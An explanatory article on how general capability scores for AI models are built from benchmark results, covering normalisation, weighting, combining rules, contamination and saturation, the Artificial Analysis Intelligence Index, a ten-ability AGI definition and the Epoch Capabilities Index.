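# Measuring an AI Model's General Capability by Combining Benchmark Scores

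## What a general capability score is and how scores are combined

A general capability score is a single number meant to express how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model performs across many kinds of task. Developers, researchers and regulators compute it from the model's results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One benchmark might contain several hundred school mathematics problems, and another might contain faulty computer programs for the model to repair. A number computed from results on several benchmarks is called an aggregate score, or index. Most models scored this way are large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write programs and carry out longer jobs with software tools.

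### From one benchmark to many

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a task and a metric, which together stand for a phenomenon that can't be observed directly. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric counts an answer as right only if it matches the reference answer exactly. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon, or more loosely, whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. It can fail for ordinary reasons. For example, candidates take the American mathematics competition AIME without a calculator, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those problems would not predict how it handles larger numbers, where language models struggle.

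Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 78 percent came with a definition of what they were supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers nonetheless tend to report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself.

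Even a perfectly valid mathematics benchmark says nothing about law or biology. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define the generality of a model $M$ as its expected performance over a whole environment of tasks:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is the model's performance on task $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $Q$ is a probability distribution that describes how often each task comes up. An aggregate samples more regions of $Q$ than a single benchmark does, and it also reduces the effect of any one test's quirks. But nobody knows what $Q$ is for "tasks in general", so whoever builds an aggregate has to choose a substitute.

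### Four choices behind every aggregate

The builder of a general capability score decides which tests to include, how to put their scores on a common scale, how much weight to give each test, and what rule to use to combine the scores. Much depends on these decisions. In a made-up example, two models take tests in biology, law and mathematics, each marked out of 100. A generalist scores 60 on all three. A specialist scores 95 in biology, 50 in law and 38 in mathematics. The specialist has the higher plain average, 61 to 60.

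A model's average depends on which tests are included. If a second biology test is added and both models score the same on it as on the first, the specialist's average rises to 69.5 while the generalist's stays at 60, even though neither model has changed. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) notes that the composition of a benchmark set affects how stable its rankings are, and proposes setting each benchmark's weight from a written description of that benchmark.

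Normalisation means rescaling scores from different benchmarks so that they can be combined. It is necessary because the same raw score can mean different things. A score of 25 percent is what guessing yields on a four-option multiple-choice test, but it may be an achievement on a set of research problems. A common method is min-max normalisation. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do data science, uses it to give the best model on each task a 1, the worst a 0, and the others scores in proportion to where they fall between the two. If a weak third model that scores 20 on every test is added to the example, the generalist averages 0.84 after min-max normalisation and the specialist 0.73, which reverses their order. This happens because the specialist's 35-point lead in biology is divided by the 75-point spread between best and worst, whereas its deficits of 10 and 22 points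 are divided by spreads of only 40.

Under min-max, then, a model's score depends on which other models happen to be in the comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) avoids this by fixing two reference scores for each benchmark, a lower one $f$ and an upper one $h$, so that a raw score $s$ becomes

$$\frac{s - f}{h - f}$$

The lower reference maps to 0 and the upper to 1, and a model that scores outside that range keeps its value below 0 or above 1. Two aggregates are therefore directly comparable only if both use the same references. Reynolds (2026) also points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that putting a legal score and a quantitative score on a shared scale from zero to one does not show that a gain of .05 is the same amount of improvement in both.

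Most builders weight every test equally, but that choice can still affect which model ranks first. In the example, the specialist leads under equal weights, which give biology 33 percent, but it would lose that lead if biology's weight fell to about 31 percent and law and mathematics shared the rest equally. Equal weights don't give tests equal influence, as Reynolds notes, because a test's influence also depends on how widely its scores vary and how they move with scores on the other tests. A test on which every model scores between 88 and 90 barely affects the order of the averages, while one on which scores run from 10 to 90 may determine it.

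The arithmetic mean is the default rule for combining scores in well-known language-test suites such as GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026). It is compensatory, meaning that a high score on one test can make up for a low score on another, point for point. The geometric mean, which is the $n$-th root of the product of the $n$ scores, penalises imbalance between them. The harmonic mean, which is $n$ divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, penalises imbalance more heavily. Another option is to take the lowest score.

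| Combining rule | Generalist (60, 60, 60) | Specialist (95, 50, 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 61 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 56.5 |
| Harmonic mean | 60 | 52.8 |
| Minimum | 60 | 38 |

A conjunctive rule requires a minimum score on every test, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. Requiring at least 55 on each test is the same as requiring the lowest score to be at least 55, so the specialist fails however high its biology score is.

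*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) puts these rules on one scale with a formula that raises each score to a power $p$, averages the results, and takes the $p$-th root. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at $p = 1$, approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, gives the harmonic mean at $p = -1$, and approaches the lowest score as $p$ decreases without limit. The lower $p$ is, the less a high score can make up for a low one. The published scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 in ten domains have an arithmetic mean of 58 and a geometric mean of 16.

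GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. One of the ten scores was zero, which would make the geometric mean zero as well. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) does the same in its own composite. A replacement a thousand times larger, still well under one percent, would have roughly doubled GPT-5's geometric mean.

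For many comparisons, the choice of combining rule makes little practical difference. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how models handle very long texts, combined three category scores for 26 models using the harmonic mean. Arithmetic and geometric means gave almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995 and no model moving more than three places. This is expected when models are strong or weak across all categories. The rule matters more when a model's scores are uneven. For example, scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an arithmetic mean of 70 but a harmonic mean of 54 (the paper prints 50.6, which does not match its own formula).

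Builders of country rankings have a procedure for checking which comparisons hold regardless of method. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) recomputes its ranking under many combinations of normalisation, weights and combining rule, then compares countries in pairs. If one country ranks above another in every version, the choice of method cannot explain its lead. The generalist and the specialist would fail this check because their order depends on the method.

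### What can spoil the scores underneath

An aggregate score inherits the faults of the benchmarks that go into it. One such fault is saturation, which occurs when the best models score so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation by comparing the gap between the first and fifth models on a leaderboard with the uncertainty in their scores. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 showed high or very high saturation. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Saturation can be good news, since near-perfect scores by every leading model on a valid test may mean that models have mastered the task.

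An aggregate score still loses information when models score near the top of a benchmark. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a toy model, in which a model's place on a general capability scale has an uncertainty of 0.75 points if it scores 50 percent on a very hard mathematics benchmark, and 4 points if it scores 95 percent. In a plain average, a saturated benchmark has almost no effect on the comparison between leading models. Min-max normalisation is worse because, if the leaders all score between 97 and 98, it stretches that one-point difference, which may be pure noise, over the full range from 0 to 1.

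Contamination means that test questions, often with their answers, were in the model's training data, so the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested for contamination in four publicly released base models, which have had only their initial training on text. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then reproduced other questions from the same test word for word, with the correct answers. When the researchers recomputed the averages over 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and from first place to last. Two of the others lost 1.5 points or less.

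Giving leaked questions zero credit can overstate the inflation, because a model might have solved some of them unaided. But the method catches only verbatim leaks, so the true inflation could be above or below 16.6 points.

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect of exposure by experiment. Singh wrote 2,048 new groups of programming tasks whose answers depended on arbitrary facts that no model could work out, then trained paired copies of two models so that only one copy in each pair had seen the facts behind a given task. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. These figures can't be used to correct scores on ordinary benchmarks, where an unexposed model can do better than guess. A gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks, so rewording a leaked test is not enough to remove the advantage of having seen it.

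Elicitation covers the prompts, tools and computing budget that evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and retry, can substantially change the model's measured capability on the same benchmark. Its procedure was deliberately simple and left out more elaborate search strategies, so it presents its results as a conservative lower bound on what extra computing at test time can achieve. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* argues that choices at every stage of running a benchmark make any two scores hard to compare. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that standard software packages use different prompts and settings even for GPQA Diamond, an established set of science questions. When Anthropic, the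 developer of the Claude models, ran a test of command-line work called Terminal-Bench 2.0, as many as 6 percent of tasks failed because of faults in the computing infrastructure, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Effects like these could matter in the worked example, where a single point separated the two models.

### Three uses of a general score

People use general scores to describe progress, to decide which models a rule covers, and to warn of danger. Evidence that is enough for one use may not be enough for another. Reynolds makes this point by distinguishing four roles for a score, which can describe test results, measure a capability, predict something else, or inform a decision. Describing test results mostly requires correct sampling, scoring and arithmetic, but each of the other roles requires its own evidence.

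Of the uses of a general capability score, describing progress tolerates errors best, because a chart of the best score over the years can still show the trend if a few models are scored too high or too low. But the scale must stay consistent as old benchmarks saturate and new ones replace them, and a plain average of benchmark scores does not. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests together, is one attempt to create such a scale.

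A one-point difference in score can decide whether a rule covers a model. A rule that covers every model averaging above 60.5 includes the specialist but not the generalist, while one that covers only models scoring at least 55 on every test does the reverse. Under the second rule, a developer could also keep a very strong model exempt by leaving it weak on one test.

Lawmakers have mostly avoided these problems by using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, includes a training compute threshold. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, leaked test questions can't inflate it, and nobody has to decide how much weight each benchmark gets. But training compute measures an input, so two models with the same amount can differ widely in ability because of their data and training methods. A finished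 model can also often do more when it uses more computation to answer. A small model with one outstanding skill may fall far below any compute threshold.

Warning of danger is the most demanding use of a general score. A dangerous capability is one that could enable severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. If such capabilities rise along with general ability, a general score is an early, easily obtained sign that a model needs closer testing. Whether they do is an empirical question. Either way, combining scores can hide a dangerous capability. The specialist scores 95 in biology but only 61 overall under the arithmetic mean and 38 under the minimum, which is the strictest rule about generality and hides the most here. Poor elicitation also makes a model look less dangerous, because a score obtained with too little effort understates what a determined user could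 get out of the model.

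## Averages: public leaderboards and a ten-ability definition of AGI

Public leaderboards usually rank AI models by some form of average over benchmark scores. A 2025 proposal also uses an average to measure how close a model is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI with the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. An average is easy to compute and explain, but a model's average depends on which tests are included and, in some versions, on which other models are on the list.

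### Win rates and unrelated models

Researchers at Stanford University launched HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) in 2022. They tested models on a broad set of tasks and ranked them by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model outscored on each task, averaged across tasks. Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely downloadable models, simply averaged each model's scores on six tests for its Open LLM Leaderboard. In 2024 it replaced all six with harder ones and rescaled the scores so that random guessing earned zero.

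Mean win rate needs no normalisation, because only the order of the models on each test counts. But a model's result depends on which other models are in the comparison. For example, if model A beats model B on three of five tests and loses the other two, A's mean win rate is 60 percent and B's is 40 percent. Then a model C is added that comes last on the first three tests and between B and A on the other two. A stays at 60 percent, because it still beats every other model on three tests and none on two. B rises to 70 percent, because it now beats one of its two rivals on three tests and both on the other two. B now ranks first, although neither A's nor B's test scores have changed and C is worse than B on every test.

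A plain average of raw scores doesn't have this problem, since nothing C does can alter the averages of A and B, but it has a related one. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treated a set of tests as an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, applies directly to leaderboards that combine rankings. With three or more candidates, no rule can always respect a unanimous preference and also ignore irrelevant candidates, unless a single voter decides everything. Zhang and Hardt then studied seven existing leaderboards that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. They measured how much the tests disagreed about the order of the models (diversity) and how far changes that ought to be irrelevant moved the final ranking (sensitivity). Leaderboards with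 more diverse tests had more sensitive rankings.

If every test ranks the models in the same order, any reasonable way of combining the scores gives that order too, but the extra tests add little. Tests that cover different abilities will sometimes rank the models differently, and the final order then depends on the weights and the rule for combining the scores.

Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, objects to averaging raw scores. Leading models score between 50 and 80 percent on one science benchmark and close to 95 percent on an older common-sense benchmark, so a weighted average of the two mixes difficulty, scale and spread into a number that means little. Hudson instead computes Elo ratings, which are best known from chess. Each benchmark on which two models both have scores counts as a match between them, and the higher-scoring model takes rating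 points from the other. This makes 452 very different benchmarks comparable without rescaling them. But a win by a tenth of a point counts as much as a win by forty points, and the ratings again depend on which models are in the pool.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from October 2026, is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories, each of which counts for a quarter of the total. The company Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, with the same prompts and settings for every model as far as possible. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic and Google both cite the index, and that it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first with a score of 65.

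| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase | Produce documents for simulated business projects lasting several weeks | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Complete workflows across simulated business software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change code in real open-source projects | 15% |
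| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical jobs through a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Complete research tasks through a command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve 40 research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer 3,000 factual questions without making things up | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 questions from a very hard academic exam | 10% |

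Most of these tests yield a percentage, which can go straight into the average. AA-Briefcase yields an Elo rating, because its graders compare the work of two models and pick the better one. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a scale from 0 to 1:

$$s = \frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000}$$

Any result below 0 becomes 0 and any result above 1 becomes 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its medium setting, has a fixed rating of 1000, so it scores 0.25 on this test and earns 3.75 index points from it. A gain of 100 Elo adds 0.75 index points. Artificial Analysis also freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, which avoids the problem with model C in the example above because a newcomer can't change the scores of models already listed. When Raschka (2026) copied the results into a public gallery of model designs, he noticed that the published parts of an index score don't always add up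 to the total. This happens because the Elo on a model's page can change later, while the Elo used in its index score stays fixed.

Artificial Analysis grades AA-Briefcase with a panel of three language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce the risk that a grader favours work from its own model family.

The index lets high scores on some tests make up for low scores on others, but the scoring within some tests is much stricter. A model gets no credit for an AutomationBench-AA task if it breaks a single guardrail, for a GDP.pdf task unless it meets every criterion, or for a FrontierCode task if it fails any check that would stop a project's maintainers from accepting the code. Scoring details can matter as much as the weights. On AutomationBench-AA, the index uses a score that gives partial credit for unfinished workflows. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned 68.5 percent by that measure,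 but Artificial Analysis reports that it completed only 41.6 percent of the workflows in full.

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, is a good example of compensation. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that it took first place on the index with 61 points, even though its hallucination rate had risen by 14 percentage points to 50 percent. The model answered more often when it was unsure. The hallucination measure then made up 4 percent of the index, so the increase lowered Opus 5's score by about half a point. For someone using the model to look up medical or legal facts, that increase could easily outweigh all the model's gains.

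The total also doesn't show how uneven a model is. Raschka's gallery lists Mistral Large 4, from the French developer Mistral, at 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A model that scored 26 in all four categories would get the same total. The leading models are uneven too. No model led all nine tests when version 5 came out, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude Opus 5.5, first overall with 58 points, led three of them, and GPT-6 Astra led Terminal-Bench-Science and the physics test. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that scored 46 overall, led Terminal-Bench 4.0.

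Each score is for a model at a particular effort setting, which controls how much computation the model uses to answer. Claude Opus 5.5's score differs by 23 index points between its lowest and highest settings, nearly twice the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its cost per task rises from about one dollar to about ten. A claim that one model scores higher than another is therefore incomplete without the settings.

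Artificial Analysis publishes separate indexes for professions such as law, healthcare and finance, which weight capabilities by how often they come up in each field's work. This partly solves the problem that nobody knows how often each kind of task occurs "in general", because for a field like accountancy one can at least look at what accountants do. The general index has no comparable evidence to base its weights on, so giving each of its four parts a quarter of the weight is a convention.

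### Nine versions in one year

Artificial Analysis issued nine versions of the index in 2026, from 4.0 in January to 5.0.1 in November. By the last version, six of January's ten tests were gone and the other four had been replaced by revised or harder versions. The company dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, because the best models had saturated it. Its other main reason for changing the tests was to limit gaming, since developers can train on public questions. Tests with private questions or answers made up 20 percent of the index's weight in version 4.1, 40 percent in 4.2, and 60 percent in 5.

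The scores of unchanged models moved a great deal as a result.

| Model | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73 (version 3.0) | about 50 (version 4.0) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 (version 4.1) | 51 (version 4.3) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 (version 4.1) | 50 (version 4.3) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 (version 4.1) | 47 (version 4.3) |
| GLM-5.3 | at least 42 (version 4.3) | 32 (version 5.0) |

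Aigazine, a small news site, reported the 73 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie* reported the fall to 50 a few weeks later. A reader who ignored the index's version numbers would conclude that the best model at the end of 2025 was better than Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the index a year later with 65.

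A uniform fall would be harmless, like a change from Fahrenheit to Celsius, but the falls in the table are not quite uniform. Claude Fable 5 lost 10 points between versions 4.1 and 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 12, so a gap of one point between them became a gap of three. Version 5 brought a much larger shift. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, had widened from 3 points to 12. The figure of 12 depends on counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its developer hadn't yet released the weights. The best models that people could download at the time scored 32, which makes the gap 26.

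IT之家 attributes the wider gap to private questions, which it says removed the gains developers had made by optimising for public ones. That may be part of the reason, but the same article says the gap is most obvious on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is a private test. On HLE-Diamond, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent and Kimi K3.1 Pro 37 percent. This difference alone accounts for about 3 of the 12 index points. Version 5 also changed the difficulty and subject matter of the tests, so we can't tell from the wider gap how much of the open models' earlier standing was due to contamination.

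Benchmark tests saturate and leak if they aren't replaced, but replacing them means an index's scores can no longer be compared over time. Artificial Analysis explained in September that it had held back updates to keep its index stable while several major models came out, then decided that the index was no longer keeping up with the best models. It now uses the Intelligence Index to compare current models and a new Progress Index to track change over time. Artificial Analysis describes the Progress Index as an estimate based on item response theory. It covers the main language models released since November 2022, and according to IT之家, its design draws on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

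### Faults in the tests underneath

An error in one test's score shifts a weighted average by the error times the test's weight. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, counted for 10 percent of the index in September 2026. Until that month, the grading software failed any program that ran longer than 60 seconds, even if it was correct. Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 300 seconds. If the old limit wrongly failed 5 percent of a model's programs, the model lost half an index point.

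Half a point can matter because the top models score so close together. On version 4.3, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53, and the next two models scored 51 and 50. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between top models was shrinking, which makes such errors more important. An error that affects every model equally doesn't change the ranking, but this one would have affected models that write correct but slow code, and the average score doesn't show that.

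Changes in grading can also affect scores. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the language models that grade the answers to three tests and updated a fourth test. It reported that scores rose slightly overall and that the models' order stayed largely the same. Claude Opus 5, which had scored 61 at its release two weeks earlier, received a 63.

An average can also mislead even when every answer is marked correctly, if the mix of questions doesn't match the name on the score. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) looked for this mismatch in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that researchers long treated as a measure of general ability. It has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to business ethics. Each question counts the same, so fields with more questions have more weight. Only 3,153 questions are on science, technology, engineering and mathematics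 (STEM), and the other 10,889 make up 78 percent of the test. A model that improves by 10 percentage points on the STEM questions raises its overall score by 2.2 points, while the same improvement on the other questions raises it by 7.8 points.

This would hardly matter if both groups of questions measured the same ability. To find out, Paquin and Jain fitted two statistical models to the answers of 1,000 open-weight language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. One gave each language model a single ability, and the other gave it separate abilities for STEM and for everything else. The two-ability version better predicted answers that the researchers had held back. The two abilities were still very close, with a correlation of 0.965 out of a maximum of 1. For 83.5 percent of the language models, they differed by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation. The clearest exceptions were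 models tuned for reasoning, such as Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, which was considerably stronger in STEM than its overall score suggested.

Even a small difference between abilities can affect which model someone chooses. Of the 50 models with the best overall MMLU scores, 92 percent were also in the top 50 on the non-STEM questions, but only 78 percent were in the top 50 on STEM. Someone choosing a model for technical work from the overall list would therefore be choosing from a group in which 22 percent weren't in the top 50 on STEM. Paquin and Jain checked how much of this had to do with STEM in particular. When they drew random sets of questions as small as the STEM set, 14.4 percent of the top 50 dropped out. When they drew whole subjects at random, 22.4 percent did. The mismatch still matters to users, but any similar selection of subjects would produce about as much of it, so it isn't separate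 evidence that STEM ability is distinct.

They have weaker evidence for their more ambitious claim, that MMLU mainly measures recall of facts and gives too little weight to reasoning. Paquin and Jain computed nine features of each question's wording, such as the length of its chain of reasoning steps and the density of names, and tested whether these predicted difficulty in the same way for STEM and non-STEM questions. Together the features explained less than 4 percent of the variation in difficulty. After the strictest statistical corrections, only the density of names clearly behaved differently in the two groups. Questions with more names were harder in STEM but not elsewhere. The division into STEM and non-STEM is also a rough stand-in for reasoning and recall, as Paquin and Jain acknowledge. College biology requires a lot of memorising, while formal logic, which MMLU's designers placed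 outside STEM, requires very little.

Guessing can make averages misleading. A model that guesses on a four-option test still gets 25 percent right, so a weak model has little accuracy to lose when questions need longer reasoning. In one of Paquin and Jain's checks, this made stronger models appear to lose far more accuracy than weaker ones. When they built the guessing floor into their statistical model, only a small effect remained.

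MMLU is less useful for comparing the newest models, since the leading ones now score above 90 percent on it, but its weighting method is still common. Whenever a leaderboard pools questions and reports the percentage correct, the largest group of questions counts the most, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Ten abilities with equal weight

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) started from a list of human abilities rather than from existing tests. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which grew out of more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding a few underlying abilities behind the results of many tests. The theory has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues used ten broad abilities,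 adapted human tests to measure each one in AI models, and weighted each at 10 percent to emphasise breadth. They combined the results into an "AGI Score", on which 100 percent means AGI.

They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. The table shows each model's score on each ability as a percentage of the marks available for that ability.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
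| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 50 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **AGI Score** | **27** | **58** |

GPT-4 scored zero in four abilities: on-the-spot reasoning, long-term memory storage, and visual and auditory processing. GPT-5 scored zero only in long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information. A language model's parameters don't change while people use it, so it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless other software saves notes for it. GPT-5 gained 31 points over GPT-4, but none of them came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. GPT-5 already has the maximum score in mathematics and reading,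 so further improvement in those two abilities won't raise a later model's AGI Score above GPT-5's.

That cap is an advantage over a leaderboard because a developer can't raise the score indefinitely by improving what the model is already good at. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of competing definitions of AGI, sees another advantage in the list of abilities, which psychologists settled before the argument over AI began, so nobody can quietly narrow it to suit a particular model. The review also notes that the method checks coverage of different domains but doesn't require a model to transfer its skills to new conditions. Choosing the weights and adapting the tests remain matters of discretion.

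Even with equal weights, the result depends on how the abilities are divided. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces an overview of CHC theory that lists 16 broad abilities, with long-term storage and retrieval as a single entry. Hendrycks and colleagues count storage and retrieval separately, so long-term memory, GPT-5's weakest area, makes up a fifth of the AGI Score. If it counted as one ability, and GPT-5's score for it were 20, the average of the two parts, GPT-5's AGI Score would be 62 percent instead of 58.

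### The objection to the arithmetic mean

Fourati accepts the ten abilities and objects to averaging them. An arithmetic mean treats abilities as if they were independent and could substitute for each other, so excellent mathematics can hide a complete lack of memory. His alternative is the family of generalised means. For $n$ scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ it is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

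A lower $p$ gives a strong ability less power to offset a weak one. Since no particular $p$ is obviously correct, Fourati proposes averaging the result over the whole range from $-1$ to $1$:

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

A model that scores the same in every ability keeps that score under this measure, while a model with uneven scores loses points. Replacing each zero with one millionth of full marks gives the two OpenAI models the following scores.

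| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean ($p = 1$) | 27 | 58 |
| $p = 0.5$ | 15 | 50 |
| Geometric mean ($p = 0$) | 0.2 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Average over $p$ from $-1$ to $1$ | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5 scores about a quarter of the maximum on Fourati's measure and more than half on the AGI Score. Both measures show a large improvement between the two models.

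GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage accounts for almost all of the difference between 58 and 24. Its scores in the other nine abilities are not especially uneven, with an arithmetic mean of 64 and a geometric mean of 59. If it had scored 10 for storage, its arithmetic mean would have risen by one point, to 59, and its geometric mean from 16 to about 50. A model with full marks in nine abilities and a zero in the tenth would have an arithmetic mean of 90 but score 38 on Fourati's average. When a single zero lowers an average this much, the result depends heavily on the tests for the weakest ability, where a slightly easier question could turn a zero into a ten.

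The objection is also weaker against the definition of AGI itself than against scores below 100 percent. Because each ability contributes at most 10 points, a model reaches 100 percent only with full marks in all ten. Every mean in the family gives 100 in that case, and the arithmetic mean is in effect a conjunctive rule. Below 100 percent, strong abilities can compensate for weak ones. A model can reach 90 percent with no long-term memory storage, and "90 percent of AGI" would then be a poor description of an assistant that cannot remember the previous day's work.

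How much such a gap should count depends on the work. Someone who asks a model to prove a theorem or translate a letter loses nothing if the model forgets the exchange, and for that person the arithmetic mean may be too harsh. On a project that runs for months, forgetting could cancel out most of the model's other strengths, and a rule close to taking the minimum score would describe the model better. No single value of $p$ fits both cases, and averaging over many values doesn't show which case applies to a given user. Listing the ten scores separately takes only ten lines and lets users judge how much a gap matters for their own work.

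## The Epoch Capabilities Index

Average scores are comparable only if every model is tested on the same benchmarks, and replacing old benchmarks breaks the comparison with earlier scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to solve both problems. It puts models from different years on one scale, even if they have never been tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has published the index since 2025.

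Like a saturated benchmark, one that is too hard can't distinguish between some models, because a weak model and an even weaker one both score 0. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Researchers then switch to harder tests and rarely go back to run the older models on them, so the table of results has many gaps. The first study behind the index covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, leaving about four-fifths of the table empty.

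A plain average over such a table would inflate the scores of models tested only on easy benchmarks. To avoid this, the ECI includes an estimate of how hard each benchmark is.

### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Item response theory (IRT) has long allowed examiners to compare students who sat different exams, by placing students and questions on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to whole benchmarks. Each AI model has a capability $C$, and each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$. Together they give the score to expect:

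$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50 percent. As capability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. A larger slope makes the curve steeper.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

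| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above ARC-AGI's difficulty. Multiplying 4.6 by the benchmark's slope of 0.21 gives 0.966, so the model's predicted score is $1/(1 + e^{-0.966})$, or 0.72. A steep benchmark like ARC-AGI separates models sharply, but only within a narrow range of capability, while the less steep WeirdML separates them less clearly over a much wider range.

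The formula can also be turned round to convert a score $s$ into a capability:

$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

A score of 72 percent on ARC-AGI indicates a capability of about 150, while the same score on WeirdML indicates about 157. This conversion normalises the scores by accounting for how hard each benchmark is and how quickly scores on it rise with capability.

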